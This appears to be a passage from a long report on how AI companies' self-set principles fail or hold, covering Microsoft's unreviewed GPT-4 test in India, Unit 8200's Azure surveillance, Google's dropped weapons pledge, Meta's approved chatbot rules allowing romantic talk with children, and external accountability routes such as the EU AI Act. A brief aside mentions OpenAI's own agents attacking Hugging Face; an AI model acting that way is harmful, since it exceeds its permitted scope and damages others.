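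Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which summarises an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without clearance and against OpenAI's advice, and later confirmed the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

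Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, so it was weak evidence on its own. It is much stronger now that Microsoft has confirmed the part it had flatly denied. The details about the missing approval still come mainly from Kokotajlo and the magazine.

A limited trial with members of the public can harm them just as a launch can, even though Microsoft could argue that a trial isn't a release and that developers have to try a model on real people at some point. The people in India reportedly didn't know which model they were using. The rule was also supposed to apply before deployment, when a reviewer can still ask for changes.

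There is some doubt about which rule applied in 2022. Shaw referred to a predecessor of the safety board, but Microsoft dates the joint board's procedures to 2021. Either the company had a formal board and didn't consult it, or it had something less formal than it later described.

The early complaints came about three months before Roose's conversation, which was enough time to investigate why the chatbot turned hostile. If Kokotajlo is right, the board had reports of this behaviour and let the launch go ahead, so the reviewers' failure to act was a problem as well as the bypass. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

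### Two reviews of one military customer

Microsoft's dispute over the Israeli military concerned a customer's conduct. Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. A separate code of conduct for AI requires them to keep humans in control and forbids harmful uses.

On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian publication *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit that does roughly the same job as the US National Security Agency. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

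+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure. The unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and it could now keep those of millions of people. Sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several others credited the system with preventing attacks on Israelis.

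By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents didn't show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. It said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

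Microsoft had already investigated the military's use of its technology once. The second review, which followed the press reports, reached a different conclusion:

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Result announced | 15 May 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| Allegation | The military used Azure and AI to target or harm people in Gaza | A military unit used Azure to store civilians' calls |
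| Investigators | Microsoft and an unnamed outside firm | The law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, alongside Microsoft |
| Evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages |
| Finding | No evidence of harm or of any breach of the terms | Evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s report |
| Action | None announced | Microsoft disabled some of the customer's storage and AI services |

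In its account of the first review, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. But the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own cloud, so neither limitation explains why the first review missed them.

The first investigators probably missed the evidence that Microsoft later cited partly because of how their question was worded. Reviewers looking for evidence that Azure had been used to hurt people could easily overlook a large storage bill, whereas reviewers with a report about a particular unit, country and type of data would know where to look. The later evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, which appears in Microsoft's own business records, so the first investigators could presumably have found the same figures.

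Microsoft's headquarters may also have had bad information. The *Guardian* reported that senior Microsoft executives worried that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew during the first review, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* concludes that headquarters had incomplete information. It also cites an allegation that Microsoft gave Israeli military intelligence units about 19,000 hours of engineering support. That would be about ten engineers working full time for a year, so someone at the company probably knew roughly what the units were building.

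Readers should therefore have given the phrase "no evidence" little weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought misuse was 50% likely before the first review, and that such a review would uncover real misuse one time in five. After it found nothing, that person should still have thought misuse about 44% likely:

*(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44*

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, the company's president, told employees that two principles had guided the second review. The first was that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The second was that it respects its customers' privacy, so investigators never opened the ministry's files. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself because of the privacy principle.

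Microsoft's rule against opening customers' files and its ban on mass surveillance both come from its commitment to privacy, but the rule protects customers while the ban protects the people they record. Most customers would be right to object if Microsoft read their files whenever it suspected misuse. But because of the rule, Microsoft can hardly ever confirm mass surveillance directly, so it depends on billing records, its own engineers and leaks.

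An impact assessment might not have helped, because the Responsible AI Standard applies to AI systems and storing audio files is an ordinary cloud service. The ministry's AI services would have been easier to bring under the Standard, but it isn't public whether anyone submitted the project for a Sensitive Use review.

Microsoft's decision to disable the services came 50 days after the report. It was a real sanction, but it probably didn't stop the surveillance. The *Guardian* found that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

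Microsoft kept its other work with the ministry, including cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) reports that in October 2025, Amnesty International and other groups called on Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli authorities.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, closes the matter. Covington had finished its work and its factual findings had not changed. Microsoft announced five follow-up steps:

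1. strengthen its checks before signing contracts related to national security;
2. look again at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries;
3. review its acceptable-use policies periodically, and when circumstances change;
4. give employees clearer guidance on those policies;
5. let employees report concerns about technology, anonymously if they wish, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

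The steps address the likely causes fairly well. The second step matters because an employee with an Israeli security clearance might be legally unable to tell headquarters what a military customer is doing. Microsoft hasn't said whether this happened. In August 2025 it promised to share the second review's factual findings, but in the final summary it repeated the brief description from September and didn't say whether the unit carried out mass surveillance on Azure, how much data was involved or who at Microsoft knew.

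### Google's deleted pledge

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles included a list of applications that Google would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* describes three of them:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
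- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, confirmed the change from screenshots of the earlier page. Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

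The 2018 principles ruled out categories of product, whereas the 2025 principles describe a way of making decisions. An employee asked to build a missile targeting system could have cited the 2018 principles and refused. Under the 2025 principles, the same employee would have to argue that the oversight wasn't appropriate or that the system conflicted with international law. Lawyers can dispute both points at length, and many weapons are legal.

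Google defended the change in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They gave three main reasons:

1. AI had developed rapidly since 2018 and was no longer a niche technology.
2. Countries were competing for leadership in AI in an increasingly complex world.
3. Democracies should lead that competition, and companies and governments that share values such as freedom and respect for human rights should work together.

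The third reason is the strongest. Someone who thinks democracies need capable armed forces can reasonably believe that a leading AI company should help them, and that a complete ban on weapons work leaves the job to less careful companies. This reason is much less convincing as a defence of removing the surveillance pledge, which only ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. A government committed to human rights should not want that kind of surveillance.

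The first reason could just as well support keeping the list. A technology can do more damage when more people use it, and its popularity doesn't make a weapons pledge out of date. The second reason is a fair description of the world, but such a pledge is supposed to withstand commercial and political pressure. If a company keeps its pledge only until a competitor abandons a similar one, the pledge adds little to what the company would have done anyway.

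Critics also objected to how Google announced the change. When the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson pointed to the blog post, which didn't mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator, made the same complaint in a letter to the company. The closest the post came to mentioning them was a commitment to pursue AI responsibly "throughout the development and deployment lifecycle", which Markey called vague. Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) describes the change as another step away from the company's old motto, "Don't be evil".

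Rewriting a principle openly has some merit, because a company misleads people if it leaves a promise on its website that it no longer intends to keep, and customers and employees can respond to an honest change. But Google published its reasons without clearly stating what it had removed, so readers had to find the old page to see what had changed. It could have shown both versions side by side, explained each deletion and given employees some notice.

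In this case, unlike the others, Google changed what would count as a breach, and no particular product broke the pledge. Conduct that would have violated its principles in January 2025 might have complied with them in March.

### The rules that Meta approved

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a Meta document of about 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could do on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had reviewed and approved the rules, according to Fudzilla's *Meta's AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025).

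Meta's chatbot rules made it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", as quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. They prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role play. They also allowed inaccurate medical advice and arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to Horwitz (2025), in *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*.

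Meta confirmed that the document was real but said it didn't comply with the company's broader policies. It later added new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots. In a letter, Senator Markey accused the company of revising the rules only after Reuters had made them public. He had written to Meta about chatbots and young people nearly two years earlier, in September 2023.

Meta's explanation is hard to reconcile with the sign-off. The rule on children looks deliberate, even if a few bad sentences could go unnoticed in 200 pages and a lawyer checking the medical section might never have read the one on children. Somebody considered how far a chatbot should go with a child, decided that romance was acceptable, and put the limit at sex. If that contradicted Meta's broader policies, the people responsible for those policies either didn't see the contradiction or accepted it.

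The reviewers may have been looking for the worst thing a chatbot might do. A team that spends months deciding where to stop sexual role play may come to see everything short of that limit as safe. Commercial pressure could also have contributed, since a chatbot that flirts may keep people talking longer. Both explanations are guesses without the record of what the reviewers discussed.

The document also had more influence than a mistaken memo would have, because developers use rules like these to judge a chatbot's answers. A tester who followed them would have passed a romantic conversation with a 13-year-old, so a chatbot could have had thousands of such conversations and still received a high safety score.

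Several departments had already signed off, so more internal approval probably wouldn't have helped. Outside review might have helped, because almost any parent who saw the sentence would have objected. This suggests that a company should show its most sensitive rules to people outside it before adopting them.

### How the five problems came to light

| Case | What happened | Who drew attention to it | What changed |
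|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's facial analysis | A principle changed the product | Academics and activists, over several years | Microsoft withdrew the features from sale and kept them for accessibility apps |
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft reportedly bypassed review | Users, then a former OpenAI employee | Microsoft eventually confirmed the test |
| Unit 8200 | A customer's use escaped the first review | Journalists with leaked documents | Microsoft disabled some services and announced five follow-up steps |
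| Google's pledge | Google rewrote the principle | Journalists who compared the old and new pages | Google no longer promises to avoid weapons or certain surveillance |
| Meta's chatbots | Reviewers approved the conduct | A journalist with an internal document | Meta revised the rules and added protections for teenagers |

The categories overlap a little. Microsoft says reviewers approved the wider release of GPT-4 in Bing, so the later part of that case resembles Meta's. Some of the features that Microsoft withdrew in 2022 had been on sale while its principles were in force, so earlier reviews had either approved them or never covered them.

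These categories need different remedies. OpenAI could have prevented a bypass by withholding access to GPT-4 until the safety board had signed a form. A signature requirement would not have stopped Meta's rules, because everyone required to sign them had done so. With a customer like Unit 8200, the best time to act is probably before the contract, when a supplier can ask what the customer intends to store and refuse the business if it won't answer. No internal check can stop the senior executives responsible for a principle from changing it.

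Insiders were essential in at least three cases, even though outsiders made the problem public. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Microsoft employees spoke to reporters about Unit 8200, and Reuters obtained a document that Meta had kept internal. Much outside scrutiny therefore depends on employees willing to take a risk.

The published rules made a difference once the facts were known. Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance, so the company could not easily argue that the customer had done nothing wrong, and the dispute was about what had happened. The Unit 8200 decision also shows that a company will sometimes act even when money is at stake. In 2023, Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. But the company acted only after newspapers reported the story, when keeping the customer also had a downside.

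### The cases nobody hears about

These five cases can't show how often principles work. They are famous because something went wrong or a company announced a change, and two large groups of cases are missing.

The first is quiet successes. If a Microsoft reviewer persuades a team to drop a harmful feature before launch, journalists have nothing to report. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, for example, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help in finding hostages. The company says it approved some requests and denied others, but it hasn't described the refusals, which may have been important.

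The second is failures that nobody has discovered. The Unit 8200 project ran for more than three years before the press reported on it, and without the leaked documents, the result of Microsoft's first review might still stand. There could be many similar projects at companies whose employees don't talk to reporters.

Both gaps make it risky to compare companies by their scandals. If one company stops 90 of 100 harmful launches and another stops only 10 of 100, but journalists uncover five failures at each, the two will look equally responsible. Microsoft appears in three of the five cases here, but it publishes more about its decisions than many companies, which gives critics more to examine.

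Fujitsu appears in none of them. No well-known public case seems to show the company giving up a contract to keep a pledge in its AI Commitment, or breaking such a pledge. This is weak evidence of good conduct, because Fujitsu mostly builds systems for other organisations. If its loan screener wrongly refused immigrants, reporters would probably write about the bank.

Fujitsu's best-known scandal involves Horizon, the accounting software it supplied to the UK Post Office, which introduced it in branches from 1999. Faults in Horizon made it look as though money was missing, and hundreds of branch managers were wrongly convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. Horizon isn't an AI system, and it was in use long before Fujitsu made its five pledges in 2019, so the scandal doesn't show whether the company has kept them.

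The case does show why the fifth pledge, which includes tracing the causes when something goes seriously wrong, could matter. The branch managers spent years trying to establish that the software was at fault. A public inquiry later asked Fujitsu how its policies and practices had changed in response to the concerns, and one of its directors answered for the company in September 2024 in *Fifth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2024). Fujitsu has not had to give a similar public account of its AI Commitment.

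## Who outside a company can hold it to its own principles?

Nobody outside a company can easily make it keep a principle as general as fairness. Regulators, courts and investors have more power to hold it to specific claims, and researchers and employees can sometimes embarrass it into changing a product. Some governments have passed laws about impact assessments, but under most of these laws the results go to an authority, if to anyone, and not to the public.

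### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament or a single person, such as a journalist. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing about the European Union, which critics accused of making policy without answering for it. Researchers have since applied his test to AI.

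Bovens breaks the definition into seven elements. The table applies them to a case in which the developer writes and approves the assessment of the bank's loan screener and never publishes it.

| Element | Product team and the company's reviewers | Company and refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| There is an actor and a forum | Yes | No, because applicants don't know the assessment exists |
| The actor has an obligation to the forum | Yes, under company policy | No |
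| It must explain and justify | Yes | No |
| The explanation concerns its conduct | Yes, though much of it is still a plan | No |
| The forum can ask questions | Yes | They can ask, but nobody has to answer |
| The forum can pass judgement | Yes | Only on the refusal, not on the assessment |
| The actor may face consequences | Yes, if reviewers can delay the release | Only if the facts come out some other way |

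The team is therefore accountable inside the company, but the company isn't accountable to the people it might harm. A company that lists "accountability" among its principles could mean either kind, and internal accountability is much easier to provide.

The consequences don't have to be formal. Bovens notes that many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but still get people redress, and that having to explain yourself in front of television cameras can be a consequence. Consequences only have to be possible, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still meet the standard for accountability. By this standard, Microsoft was partly accountable to the *Guardian* over Unit 8200, but only because somebody leaked documents.

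Publishing an assessment doesn't by itself make a company accountable, because there may be no particular forum that examines it. Consultation doesn't either, because it happens before a decision and usually involves no judgement or consequences. Microsoft AI's request for comments on its draft Code of Conduct therefore doesn't make the company accountable for how its models behave. Company advisory boards mostly fall short for the same reasons.

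### Who decides what counts as an impact?

Even a powerful forum can judge only what it is shown. Impacts are measurable stand-ins for harms, and Metcalf and colleagues argue that people have to agree on what counts as an impact rather than simply discover it. Whoever chooses the measure decides much of what the company must answer for.

The paper's main example is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which the company, now Meta, commissioned from a consultancy. Critics had accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants worked through the rights in international law. Under the right to security, they recorded that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts used to incite violence. They mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with something helpful Facebook had done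 or could do, and didn't mention the refugee crisis.

Facebook published the assessment, which companies rarely do, and removed pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including those of its commander-in-chief. Metcalf and colleagues credit the removals to both the assessment and public pressure. But the refugees had no way to object that the assessment described a risk to a right and left out what had happened to them.

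The developer of the loan screener could do the same thing without dishonesty by reporting only the gap in approval rates. In *Governing with Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Watkins and colleagues add that the result depends on when the assessment takes place, whose interests count and who is invited to take part.

Metcalf and colleagues also worry about "legal endogeneity", a term from research on how organisations respond to law. Legislators often write vague rules, and companies then decide for themselves what the rules require. If a law on AI required an "adequate" impact assessment and nobody outside the companies checked, "adequate" could come to mean whatever form they were already filling in.

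Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that only the people who build a system have the information and expertise to write its assessment. Any law on assessments therefore needs companies to cooperate and leaves them a lot of discretion, which they will tend to use to protect profits and avoid liability. For instance, a lawyer might advise the loan team not to write "this may discriminate against immigrants", because a refused applicant could later obtain the document in court.

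Selbst distinguishes two purposes of an impact assessment. The first is to make developers think about harm early, and companies can easily undermine it. The second is to leave a record of decisions and tests that helps lawmakers later, and this can work even if many companies comply badly. For example, a regulator with honest records from half the lenders in a country could learn a lot about which design choices lead to wrongful loan refusals, although the other half might well include the worst lenders.

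Hiring independent assessors wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Selbst notes that they would depend on the industry for income and need a reputation for being easy to work with.

Metcalf and colleagues agree with Selbst on most of the facts but differ on what to fix first. They want a forum that can demand changes, and they want affected people to have a say in defining the impacts. Selbst wants rules that fit the way engineers already work, so that useful records exist at all. Metcalf's team has the better standard for judging whether a company is accountable, but Selbst is probably more realistic about what a new regulator could achieve in its first few years.

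The two approaches can be combined. A developer could write the first draft, groups representing applicants could add impacts, and an authority could send back a poor assessment. Deng and colleagues, including Selbst, want regulators to put real accountability ahead of correct paperwork and to write rules that companies can implement.

### The best case for self-set principles

A company can write a rule much faster than a government. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies for the technical standards that would support its rules on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated. In roughly the same period, Microsoft added requirements for generative AI, issued guidance on agents, wrote a policy on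 emotional dependence on chatbots and rebuilt its whole Standard.

Companies also have the advantage of expertise, for the reason Selbst gives. The engineers who noticed that an image model was adding children to pictures could change a filter straight away. A legislator would probably never have thought to write a rule for that problem.

Companies can also go further than the law. Microsoft refused to sell facial recognition to a California police agency, and Google turned down the work on creditworthiness, both on ethical grounds rather than on a regulator's orders. A principle can apply in every country where a company does business, including those with no law on AI. Once a company publishes a rule, outsiders can quote it, as they did when Microsoft's customer appeared to have broken the company's ban on mass surveillance.

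The speed with which a company can adopt principles is a good argument for having them, but the company can also abandon them quickly. Google needed no one's permission to remove its pledge on weapons. The people with the most expertise also have bonuses that depend on the launch. Self-set rules are most useful for problems that legislators haven't reached yet, especially when fixing them costs the company little. Companies are least reliable at keeping these rules when doing so is expensive, which is when an applicant or a citizen most needs somebody else to enforce them.

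### What outsiders can use

| Lever | Who can use it | What it can compel | A result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | Regulators, and in many US states customers | An end to false claims, and sometimes payment | An order against a company that called its software free of bias |
| Securities law | Investors and financial regulators | Damages or penalties for misleading investors | $400,000 in penalties for false claims about using AI |
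| Shareholder proposal | Shareholders | A vote that management may ignore | An outside review of Microsoft's harassment policies |
| Outside testing | Researchers and journalists | Nothing | Lower error rates in Microsoft's facial analysis |
| Whistleblowing | Employees | Nothing directly | Blocked prompts in a Microsoft image generator |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Certification bodies that the company pays | Better procedures, if the company wants the certificate | A certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot |
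| Hiroshima Process report | Anyone can read it | Nothing | Published answers from Fujitsu and others |

### Deceptive promises

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. The company accepted an order not to make such claims unless it had proper tests to support them. The order included no fine, but breaking it could lead to one.

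This comes close to enforcing a fairness principle, and it worked because IntelliVision had made a claim that a test could contradict. A regulator would find it much harder to enforce Microsoft's principle that AI should treat everyone fairly, because "should" describes an aim and Microsoft could reply that it is still working towards it. But if the developer of the loan screener advertised that approval rates never differed by more than five percentage points, a 12-point gap would be strong evidence of deception.

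Consumer law also protects customers better than it protects other people. The developer's customer is the bank, so a refused applicant may never have seen the developer's promises, let alone relied on them.

Regulators are now using the same kind of law against developers of advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause might have been a response to the lawsuit, but OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including its own agents'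 attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Investors

Shareholders can sue if a company misleads them about something that matters to the share price, but American courts usually reject such claims when the misleading statement is a general one about ethics. In a 2017 case, Hewlett-Packard's shareholders argued that the company had deceived them by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. The federal appeals court in California disagreed, treating the code as aspirational and reasoning that a company can't be liable for fraud every time somebody violates its code of ethics.

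That reasoning makes sense, because otherwise a company with an ambitious code would face more lawsuits than one with no code. But it also means shareholders would probably lose a lawsuit over a pledge to "strive" for human-centred AI.

A company's factual claims about AI are easier for a regulator to check than its principles. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had falsely told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments. The case was simple because the Commission only had to establish whether the company used the technology it described.

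These cases give companies a reason to stay vague. A company that publishes a maximum gap in approval rates gives regulators, customers and shareholders something to enforce, while a competitor that publishes only a paragraph about fairness risks almost nothing. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by requiring every lender to publish the same figures.

Shareholders can also propose a resolution for a company's annual meeting. These votes generally aren't binding, but strong support is hard for a company to ignore. In 2021, about 78% of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal on how the company handled sexual harassment. Microsoft then hired a law firm to review its policies and published the results. In 2023, a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, which management opposed, won only about 21%.

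A shareholder resolution typically asks for a report, so even a successful one may only produce another document that the company writes about itself. Shareholders also want the company to make money, so they have much more reason to worry about a scandal that could hurt sales than about an unfair loan screener that nobody has noticed.

### Researchers and employees

Outside researchers with no legal power have changed companies' products. In the 2018 study Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guessed people's gender from photographs. Microsoft's software was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, Microsoft's error rate for this group had fallen to 1.5%. Amazon's software, which the first test hadn't included, was wrong for about 31%.

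Metcalf and colleagues treat this as evidence that outside audits can push companies to improve. The comparison with Amazon strengthens that evidence because it suggests that the technology hadn't simply improved everywhere. But the researchers used the same photographs both times, so part of the improvement may not have carried over to other faces. The test also couldn't establish whether anyone should use software to guess gender, a feature Microsoft eventually stopped selling.

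Such audits depend on access to the system. A researcher can send photographs to a service that anyone can buy, but can't easily test a loan screener that runs inside a bank. The researcher would have to submit hundreds of realistic applications, which could look like fraud.

Employees have the access that researchers lack. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that the company's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to innocent prompts. He reported this internally, and in March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had criticised, so the publicity seems to have achieved more than his three months of internal reports.

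The law often protects employees who report illegal conduct. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, confirms that the EU's general whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. But a company that breaks its own principles usually isn't breaking the law, so a Microsoft engineer in Dublin who reported only a breach of the company's inclusiveness principle might not be protected.

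### Certificates and voluntary reports

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to have a process for assessing how its systems affect individuals and society. An outside body audits the organisation and can issue a certificate, as one did for Microsoft 365 Copilot. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to carry out and document an impact assessment. It is guidance, so a company can't get a certificate for following it.

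A certificate gives a customer some assurance that the assessment process exists and that staff follow it. But it covers how the company manages AI and doesn't certify that any particular result is fair. The bank's supplier could have an excellent procedure for setting a maximum gap in approval rates, set the maximum at 30 percentage points, and keep its certificate. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which is the conflict Selbst describes.

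Companies also help write the standards. Fujitsu says one of its employees is an editor on the international committee and contributed to ISO/IEC 42001. Committees need people who know how AI development works, but including company employees gives the companies some influence over what they will later have to prove.

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima Process, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs its reporting framework. Organisations voluntarily answer the same questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Fujitsu submitted its report in April 2025.

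The common list of questions lets readers see what a company leaves out. One question is whether Fujitsu uses measurements to evaluate risks and whether it rewards people who report vulnerabilities. Fujitsu's reply covers its internal rules for reporting incidents and the security researchers it hears from, but not measurements or rewards. Another question is what the company publishes about its test results. Fujitsu answers that it sells mainly to businesses and public bodies, and that it explains bias, performance and ethical risks to each customer during the contract process, in as much detail as the customer requires.

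How much a bank could learn about Fujitsu's loan screener would therefore depend on how many questions it asked and how good they were, and applicants would have to rely on the questions their own bank asked. The framework gives nobody the power to demand a fuller answer, so it provides an explanation without the judgement and consequences in Bovens's test.

### Laws that require an assessment

Governments can fill that gap by making assessments compulsory and naming an authority to receive them. The main examples differ a lot in how far they go:

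| Law | Position | Who must assess | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Starts on 2 December 2027 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | The national supervisory authority |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Providers of "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, must make an effort to | The Act names nobody |
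| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 | Organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as lending | The state attorney general, on request |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | In force | Federal government departments | The public |

Article 27 would apply to the loan screener. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that anyone who uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. The duty falls on the bank, as the deployer, not on the software company. That is sensible because the bank knows who applies and what its loan officers do, but it will need the developer's help to explain how the model behaves.

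The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups it could affect, the likely harms, the human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to the authority, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment guide*. It can combine the assessment with the one that data protection law requires. Public authorities also have to put a summary of their findings in an EU database, but a private bank doesn't, so its applicants won't normally see the assessment.

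Article 27 was due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July gave organisations more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports. The European Parliament's timeline now gives 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit scoring. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

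It isn't clear what penalty a bank would face for skipping the assessment. The original Act lists the duties that carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but Article 27, which requires the assessment, isn't on the list, so the penalty depends largely on national law.

The Act's other powers are stronger. Osborne Clarke's text sets out what an authority can do about a suspect system and what a refused applicant can ask for:

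- Anyone who has grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account.
- A person whom a high-risk system significantly affects can ask the deployer to explain the role of the AI and the main reasons for the decision.
- If a system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most.
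- If a system follows the rules but still threatens people's fundamental rights, the authority can order the company to remove the risk.

The last power matters most for the loan screener, because a system can pass every test its developer chose and still treat immigrants unfairly. An authority that used this power would fully meet Bovens's definition, but it would need enough staff to notice the problem.

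The EU's AI Office has similar powers over many products that a company builds on its own model, such as a Microsoft chatbot that uses a Microsoft model. Under amendments the EU adopted in 2026, the Office's officials can enter offices, examine records, question staff and order access to the system. If a company under investigation offers commitments to put things right, the Office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. A company's own promises become enforceable this way only if they concern compliance with the Act, and only after a regulator has found grounds for suspicion.

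South Korea's law is much less demanding. A provider of high-impact AI must try to assess the effects on people's basic rights, and government bodies should favour products that have been assessed. This gives companies that sell to ministries a commercial reason to do an assessment, but a company that sells loan-screening systems to private banks has less reason to do one and no duty to show anybody the result.

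Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, would require the lender to repeat its assessment every year. The attorney general could ask for a copy but would have to keep it confidential, and applicants couldn't sue under the law. Legislators postponed the law's start date before any company had to comply, as the EU did with Article 27. Companies that prepared early for either law may be slower to prepare next time.

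Canada makes its departments publish the results of their impact assessments, which gives journalists and opposition politicians something to examine. But the assessment is mainly a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and critics cited by Metcalf and colleagues find it shallow because it doesn't require a department to explain how its system works. Selbst also cites doubts about how often departments complete the assessment when they should.

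### The lawsuit that cites the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Microsoft isn't a defendant.

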